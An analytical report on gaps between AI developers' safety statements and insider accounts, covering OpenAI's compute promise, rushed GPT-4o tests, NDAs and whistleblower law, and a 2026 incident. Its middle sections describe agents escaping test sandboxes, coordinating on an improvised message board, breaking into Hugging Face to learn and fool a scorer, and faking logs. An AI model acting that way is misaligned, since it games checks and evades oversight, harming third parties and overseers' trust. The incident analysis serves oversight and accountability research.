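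The promise was also badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count work done elsewhere in the company.

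Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money. The 1% to 2% figure happens to match what the team would have received under the most lenient reading of the promise that Kahn's source described. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, because most of the compute was due in the final year, but it had dissolved the team that expected to use it.

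The magazine also reported that when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this is accurate, the promise's vagueness matters less, because the executive responsible for the company's technology did not expect to meet it on any ordinary reading. William Saunders, a former member of the team, supported Leike in more general terms when he told the Senate that the team's leaders had left "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". No independent body has audited the figures, though OpenAI's usage records could probably settle most of the argument.

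### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first major test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The previous summer, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them, quoted in the Sun Journal's reprint of the article, said that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and had "basically failed at the process".

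An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them but accepted that the schedule had been squeezed. The team had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on rehearsals and had evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived. In April, it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested.

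The fallback is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI was bound to release the new model whatever the results, but a weaker one to the worry that hurried testers might miss something. The representative had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. But the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not identify any danger that the tests had missed. The employees mainly objected to treating a new safety process as a formality, a practice that could matter more with a dangerous model.

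Both sides therefore agreed on the most important fact, which OpenAI had not volunteered. The representative recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again," and the company promised to allow more time. Outside testers were still short of time in 2026, when Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

### Testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Toner and Saunders testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, along with two other witnesses, who had worked at Google and Meta (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, recalled that Altman had once assured him in his office that there would be safeguards and "all kinds of guardrails".

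William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, until February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI had publicly claimed to take security seriously. Saunders did not say that anyone had stolen a model, and a company has good reason not to advertise such a weakness before fixing it. An auditor with access to old security records could check his claim, but he could not have known whether OpenAI improved its controls after he left.

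His other main charge was that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", although he credited it with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities. He had already described "rushed and not very solid" safety work in a podcast interview. He resigned three months before GPT-4o's release, so his account suggests that the pressure on that model's testers was not an isolated lapse.

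Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, said that in some companies the launch date determines "how much safety work can be crammed in beforehand", when it should be the other way around. She said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She did not tie either remark to a particular model. She also blamed the immature science of testing, because even a company that is trying hard has no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. Her testimony helps explain the incentives, but it gave the senators fewer claims they could check than her podcast interview had.

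On 9 September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers, testified that the company had suppressed research into harms to children in its virtual-reality products. Meta denied this and pointed to nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, that it had approved since 2022. Both accounts could be largely accurate, because a company can approve many studies and still discourage researchers from asking questions or recording answers that might embarrass it. Although the case concerns a consumer product rather than a frontier model, outsiders face the same problem, because Meta controlled both the research and what the public saw of it.

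### Four ways an official account can fail

The table sorts the main cases into four kinds of failure, based on what the insiders allege. A developer may make a false statement, make a true statement that misleads by omitting something important, break a promise, or disclose the relevant facts but draw a conclusion that a dissenter thinks is wrong.

| Case | Kind of failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
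| ChatGPT's launch, 2022 | Omission, towards the board | Toner's account; trial testimony about the board's concern |
| Release in India without a completed review | Omission, towards the board | Press investigation; discussed at the 2026 trial |
| Information on OpenAI's safety processes | False statements | Toner's account, without public examples |
| Lawyers' clearance to skip the safety board | False statement, to a colleague | Murati under oath |
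| 20% of compute | Broken promise | Several anonymous sources; disputed meaning |
| GPT-4o's week of tests | Difference of judgement | Both sides agree on the week |
| Security of OpenAI's models | Omission, towards the public | Saunders under oath; no public audit |
| Meta's child-safety research | Omission, towards the public | Two former researchers; Meta denies it |

Omission is the most common category, with four of the eight cases, though the count depends partly on how one divides them. GPT-4o could also go under omission, because OpenAI did not disclose the compressed schedule until reporters asked, but people still dispute whether a week was enough. Someone who thinks the 20% promise was too vague to break might call it misleading instead.

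The alleged false statements were all made privately, to directors or to a colleague. None of these cases has established that a developer published a safety claim it knew to be false. A company's lawyers and communications staff can check a public statement before its release, which may make an outright falsehood less likely but gives them little reason to add an embarrassing fact. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, their public statement cited a lack of candour but gave no examples. WilmerHale later found the statement accurate, but it left OpenAI's own employees unsure what had prompted the dismissal.

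Omissions are also easier for an insider to expose than lies. She needs to know only one fact that the company left out, whereas to prove a lie she must show what the speaker knew at the time. Differences of judgement are probably more common than the table suggests, because most are settled in internal meetings. An employee who loses an argument about a pass mark has little to take to a journalist unless the company has also hidden something.

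## What can outside investigators find that a developer's report does not?

No outsider has audited OpenAI's records on the computing power it promised or on the week of tests for GPT-4o. But after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, read some of its internal logs. The researchers and OpenAI published separate reports on the same day, and two employees later described warnings they had sent to executives months before the attack. Readers can therefore compare what the company, the outside investigators and the staff each disclosed about the attack.

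### From the break-in to the August reports

An agent is a model that can use software tools and work on its own for long periods. In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well they find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Some got out through flaws in third-party software on OpenAI's research network. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and used them to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

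Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. If this timeline is right, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found out, and its failure was to miss the attack for a week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* makes it sound as if the company had kept quiet, because it counts from the start of the attack.

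OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried it out, with some safeguards switched off for the test, and that they had broken in to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI researchers told a security conference on 5 August that agents had also broken into the company's own testing infrastructure, weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's 37-page technical report and a 91-page report by METR and Redwood followed on 26 August.

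### What METR and Redwood found in the logs

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who worked for METR on contract. According to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chains of thought, and arranged conversations with staff.

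Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board that the agents had improvised from a file-sharing system, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI's July statement had mentioned two models. This was accurate, since a developer can run hundreds of copies of one model at once, but few readers would have guessed the scale of the attack from the statement.

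The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July explanation of the agents' motive. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every exercise, so they had little need to steal solutions. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected how they had got their answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some did want solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's explanation was partly right.

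A developer can protect a set of answers by storing it somewhere safer, but agents that try to fool a scorer are harder to prevent because they work against the developer's means of checking them. Some of these agents tried to change the records of what they had done, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output from a command. More reassuringly, the fakes the investigators saw were all easy to notice, they saw no agent succeed in altering the original transcripts, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

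The finding on motive relies heavily on the agents' chains of thought, which may be incomplete. The investigators also could not question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. But much of what the agents did, such as tampering with logs, makes little sense unless they were trying to fool a scorer.

### What the investigators could not examine

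OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack, so the two August reports overlap less than their shared subject suggests.

| Question | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Which period does it cover? | May to late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | To find material that would help with their tasks | Most often, to learn how the scorer worked |
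| How did the behaviour begin in training? | Traces it to May | Out of scope |
| How far did the agents get? | Gives a detailed account | Out of scope |
| Did safeguards and staff respond well? | Admits missed signals | Out of scope |
| Will the planned remedies work? | Sets out the remedies | Out of scope |

Soon after the breach became public, METR called for deeper investigation of serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI's terms let METR answer the question about motives but not the one about how they arose.

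OpenAI's own report is more informative on the second question, and franker than one might expect. During training in May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it, and others began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company also found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

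On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software behind the board crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message board. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first board. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

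A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing sequence of events, so the account is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers.

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an awkward finding. METR took no payment for the work.

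Some gaps remained after both reports. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, which would help show whether the wording encouraged or discouraged cheating. On 25 September, a separate group of engineers and researchers reported that agents had also tried to message Claude, Anthropic's model, and had used other AI models to get past a website's bot checks.

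### The warnings employees had sent

On 29 September, the New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* revealed a failure that none of these reports had brought out. It reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

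The Times saw the messages, so this is better evidence than an employee's memory of a conversation. Its headline is slightly unfair, because the executives did reply. They overruled the employees, much as Thiokol's managers overruled Boisjoly. The article doesn't specify what monitoring the employees had asked for, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would have stopped the attack. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.

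Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. He neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of emails in the remarks the Times printed.

Other evidence supports the employees' general point. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures had told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default, and that the tests produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI's timeline suggests that better monitoring would have achieved little unless someone was also willing to stop a test and delay a release. A tool raised the alarm two weeks before the attack, and the people who investigated let the test continue.

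Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Altman about the story on 29 October, in a letter signed by twenty House Democrats. The signatories complain that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the two warnings (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They ask 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November.

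The letter cites the Times for the warnings, so it does not corroborate them, but it adds that OpenAI could have told Congress about them and did not. How serious that omission was depends on what Casar had asked the first time. The people drafting the August reply may not have known about the emails, although the executives who received them did. Without the article, Casar would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

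On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. This tends to support the two employees, because it suggests that better monitoring was technically possible. It is weaker evidence that the new monitors will catch the next incident, since OpenAI already knew what this one looked like.

### The people who made the inquiry possible

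OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate although no law required it to. The inquiry happened because people outside the company asked for one, its leaders agreed, and employees helped the investigators.

Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation before METR hired him to help read the logs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That is a reason to check the findings for bias. But the report includes several facts that favour OpenAI, such as the absence of successful tampering with the transcripts, and he shared the work with two METR staff.

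OpenAI staff disagreed about the scope of the investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers who had expressed concern about Astra's monitorability, argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with the investigators.

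Glaese's concern was reasonable because a transcript may reveal how a company trains its models, which competitors would pay a great deal to know. Korbak's concern was also reasonable, since investigators can't ask for records they don't know exist. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak served as the technical point of contact. Visitors with six days to read 1,300 transcripts depend heavily on the person in that role.

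OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues that October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. One of those colleagues, Mikita Balesni, had also helped to investigate the breach. He said he feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment. It may have had nothing useful to add, but an organisation that needs a developer's permission to work there also has a reason to avoid public quarrels with it.

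### Evaluators inside the company

The August investigators visited after an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun bringing outside evaluators into their ordinary work. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving these evaluators more access.

Anthropic later announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories it considered likely to leak, including "model architectures", the internal designs of its models.

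If the arrangement works as described, it removes two weaknesses of the Hugging Face inquiry. METR's staff would already know the company's systems when something went wrong, and they might notice a problem before it became an incident. In late May, for example, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI could have heard that agents were leaving one another notes and asked who was going to stop it. Someone would still have had to tell her about the notes, because even with access to the company's offices and systems, she would not automatically have known which of thousands of test runs to look at.

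The dispute over whether Astra's design made its reasoning harder to monitor shows why excluding architectures is a serious limitation. An evaluator who can't see a model's design can still measure how much of its reasoning appears in its chain of thought, but she may not be able to explain a decline or warn that a planned design will cause one.

Anthropic's reason for the exclusion has some merit. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They accept that reviewers could leak secrets, and they suggest precautions such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Such a room might let one or two evaluators see an architecture without copying it. They argue for outside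 reviews, and some of them work at METR, which stands to gain from such reviews.

OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Such redactions may protect security but also give the company a say in what the public reads, as with the outside assessments in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI said it would soon announce continuing collaborations with several organisations.

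### Why employees hold back from reviewers

One benefit of outside review, according to Homewood and colleagues, is that employees may tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior management. They also warn that employees may withhold information from a reviewer or alter it. Their paper covers reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework, and their evidence comes mostly from auditing in other industries, but their reasons also apply to other kinds of inquiry.

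The most obvious reason is fear of retaliation by managers or colleagues. An employee may also believe that speaking up will change nothing. The two people who emailed OpenAI's executives had some grounds for believing this, because they had already asked for better monitoring and been told that the schedule came first.

A shared financial interest can also keep a whole group quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found people may act dishonestly together when they share a reward. A successful release can raise a company's share price, which benefits all the staff who own shares. A tester who tells a reviewer about a fault that delays the release costs both herself and these colleagues money.

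Both sides also have legal reasons to be cautious. An employee may not know whether her confidentiality agreement lets her answer a reviewer's question. The company may worry about creating a record that it knew of a danger and failed to act, because a court could treat this as evidence of negligence. An email in which an executive puts the schedule ahead of monitoring could be such a record.

The paper proposes several remedies:

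- anonymous surveys and reporting systems
- private interviews in which employees can trust that they will stay anonymous
- strong protection for whistleblowers
- a plain explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should tell reviewers
- bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches

Anonymity is hard to guarantee at a frontier developer. If only a dozen people worked on a test, their managers can probably guess which of them described it. Bonuses also need careful design, because staff who earn more when the company complies have a reason to hide a breach.

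Clear rules are probably the simplest remedy. Anthropic's instruction to share everything except certain categories is one such rule. Korbak wants developers to write rules for how staff may deal with auditors. He had talked to Greenblatt partly on Signal, a private messaging app that OpenAI said it had not approved for the purpose. He also said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But the fear could be real even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed him, because his former colleagues saw the investigators' main technical contact lose his job.

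### Do evaluators replace whistleblowers?

Outside evaluators can discover things that no whistleblower could have told them. Probably no one at OpenAI had followed all 1,200 agents before the investigation, and an employee who had seen a few strange messages could not have said how many agents joined the attack or why. The investigators could work this out because they had the transcripts, the time to compare them and enough expertise to understand them.

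Outside investigators are much less likely to discover what executives knew and decided. A chain of thought records why an agent wanted to trick a scorer, but not a manager's decision to keep testing. METR and Redwood had no mandate to look into that decision, and the public learned about the emails only because employees spoke to a newspaper. A wider mandate would have helped, but the investigators would still have depended on the company to find relevant emails or on an employee to mention them.

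Law firms might be better than AI evaluators at questioning people and reviewing documents. Homewood and colleagues rate firms such as METR highly for their knowledge of AI but note that they have no experience of compliance reviews, whereas law firms are skilled at interviewing staff. They suggest that firms with different strengths work together. WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal showed that legal skill is not enough if employees cannot speak to the firm in confidence.

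Outside evaluators still depend on whistleblowers, especially when a developer restricts the evaluators' access. Current rules forbid an Anthropic employee who believes that a new architecture is dangerous from describing it to METR. She can raise the matter with her managers, but if they dismiss it, she must find someone else to tell or stay silent.

Whistleblowers would also benefit from better evaluators. The two OpenAI employees had to rely on a newspaper to print their account, and it couldn't inspect the company's systems. An evaluator with access to the emails and test logs could have established what the employees asked for and when, and whether it would have caught the agents before 11 July.

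## How do contracts keep employees quiet?

An employee who wants to tell an evaluator, a regulator or a journalist what she has seen must consider the contracts she has signed. She usually signs a confidentiality agreement when she joins, and her employer may ask for further promises when she leaves. Developers rarely publish these contracts. The public knows OpenAI's 2024 terms in unusual detail because former employees gave them to the news site Vox, but knows much less about other companies' terms or what OpenAI's staff sign now.

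### Promises of silence

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids an employee from sharing non-public information about the company. It can cover an argument in a meeting as well as the design of a model. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, US law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a legitimate whistleblower for this reason, but she can't be sure beforehand that they will.

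The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law passed in 2016, offers more certainty in a narrow set of cases. It gives a person immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who reveals a trade secret because she thinks a legal release is dangerous, or who gives one to a newspaper.

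A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and already public. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's exit papers, in which signatories promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Anyone who broke this promise was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Someone bound only by an NDA could still call a published system card misleading, but this clause seemed to forbid that too. One signatory, who had since moved to METR, commented on the post that lawyers now thought the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

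OpenAI's agreement also required people who signed it to keep its terms secret "now and forever". Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who obtained it, wrote that even acknowledging the NDA would breach it (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Outsiders could therefore mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. The LessWrong post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed, including some who went on to work in safety testing or government. It suggests that anyone who is not bound should say so publicly, so that outsiders could learn more from the silence of the others. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the post read the promise not to interfere with OpenAI's business relationships too broadly. He thought it was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships.

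### Power over shares, and private arbitration

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar units, which vest, or become the employee's own, after a set period of work. Under OpenAI's exit papers, departing staff had to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. The release contained the non-disparagement clause. In two cases that Vox examined, the employee had only seven days to sign.

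When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would be unable to take part in future share sales. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees mostly have to wait for the company to organise a sale, called a tender offer. Anyone the company excludes still owns their shares but may be unable to sell them for years. OpenAI could have done this and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

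Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. A court might well have refused to enforce the bargain, because a new promise normally requires something new in return, and an employee who keeps equity she has already earned gains nothing new. The power to exclude people from tender offers would probably be harder to challenge, because a private company doesn't have to hold such offers at all.

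Even without a special clause, unvested shares can discourage an employee from leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A court would have no reason to object to an ordinary vesting schedule, even though an employee who resigns in protest loses any unvested shares.

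A compulsory arbitration clause requires an employee to take any dispute with her employer to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Employers argue that this is quicker and cheaper for everyone. The employee can still report a danger, but if the company dismisses her for doing so, no jury will hear the case and the public may never learn of it. US courts generally enforce such clauses. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that pending federal bills would bar employers from imposing them on AI whistleblowers before a dispute arises.

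### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he says that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024. OpenAI's standard exit papers included a promise never to criticise the company, which he refused to make.

Kokotajlo put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, while TIME reports about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked, he confirmed that losing it would have left the family with about 15% of its wealth, or roughly $300,000 by his own valuation.

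He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not sure what he would want to say and media attention scared him a bit. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so his refusal protected his freedom to express an opinion much more than his freedom to support it with evidence.

Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman apologised on X, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published incorporation documents for the company that held the employees' equity. Altman had signed them in April 2023, and they gave OpenAI very wide powers to cancel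 equity or block its sale. His signature made him responsible for those passages, though it doesn't prove that he had read them.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it unless the clause was mutual, with each side promising not to criticise the other. OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

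### Why an unenforceable clause still works

A former employee can ask a court to rule on a clause before she breaks it, but she must then pay for a lawsuit against a much richer company. If she speaks without a ruling, her expected cost is the value of her shares multiplied by the chance that the company carries out its threat and by the chance that a court allows it. Suppose her shares are worth $1.7 million and she is 90% confident that a court would side with her. If she is sure that the company will act, a critical blog post has an expected cost of $170,000, plus legal fees. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will act, the cost falls to $8,500. OpenAI says it never took back any equity, so the lower figure may have been closer to the truth, but someone with seven days to sign had no good way of knowing that.

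The signatory who moved to METR, however, wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She mostly wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that developers would trust her with confidential information. She thought that confidentiality agreements and developers' informal power, such as making life harder for a critic's colleagues, did more to suppress criticism than non-disparagement clauses. If she was right, OpenAI's reforms removed the most objectionable clause but left the more important causes of silence in place.

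The secrecy clause also had some effect after OpenAI stopped enforcing the rest. One person who had left in the company's early years received an email releasing him from the non-disparagement clause. He wanted to say so publicly, but noticed that he was apparently still forbidden to admit that the agreement had existed. He asked the company for permission and received it. He accepted that he might have been unusually cautious, but a less persistent person would have said nothing.

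### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen present and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories complained that they could raise their concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked developers to accept four principles:

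1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
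4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosure and first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But an employee and her employer may well disagree about whether the process was adequate, and if she publishes something dangerous by mistake, nobody can take it back.

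OpenAI had already mostly met the first principle in May. On the second, its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", although a company hotline does not by itself connect staff with a regulator or an independent expert. She welcomed "rigorous debate", which is close to the spirit of the third principle, but made no promise on the fourth in her statement. Anthropic decided in 2026 to let its staff share information with METR inside the company, which partly meets the second and third principles. But the arrangement is not anonymous, and it excludes subjects such as model architectures.

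### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the US laws that protect investors. They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the commission's staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

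Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblowers' law firm, set out four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). According to the firm, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI also allegedly demanded secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law, and made employees give up the whistleblower rewards Congress had created. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and present staff about their rights.

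OpenAI had changed its exit papers by then, but it could still be penalised for the old wording. In 2015 the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over the wording of a confidentiality form, even though KBR had agreed to correct it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that required clients to keep their settlements secret.

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 to ask for copies of any revised agreements, the number of times employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence about a complaint doesn't show whether it found a violation or dropped the case.

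Even a successful complaint would help only some dissenters. An employee could rely on the rule if she believed that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety, but probably not if she believed only that a model was dangerous.

### What a share listing would change

Staff now have more money at stake than Kokotajlo did. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Fortune (2026). One year's average is almost as much as his whole holding. Fortune also mentions reports that OpenAI planned to go public.

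A stock market listing would weaken one of the methods OpenAI used in 2024, because former employees could sell their shares without being invited to a tender offer. Existing shareholders must usually wait out a "lock-up" of several months first, and until then they still depend on the company or on finding a private buyer. In *‘I’m just stuck’*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher who had $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued. A listing would also strengthen the staff's shared interest in avoiding bad news, at least until they can sell.

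### Could narrower clauses protect real secrets?

Developers have a strong case for some confidentiality. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. For that reason, OpenAI's refusal to describe how Astra broke into a web browser is easy to defend.

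These reasons don't justify banning criticism based on public facts for life, or forbidding employees to disclose the ban. A non-disparagement clause is easier to defend when it settles a particular dispute, both sides accept it and the employee receives something she was not already owed. Even then, it could leave her free to discuss safety and to say that she had signed it.

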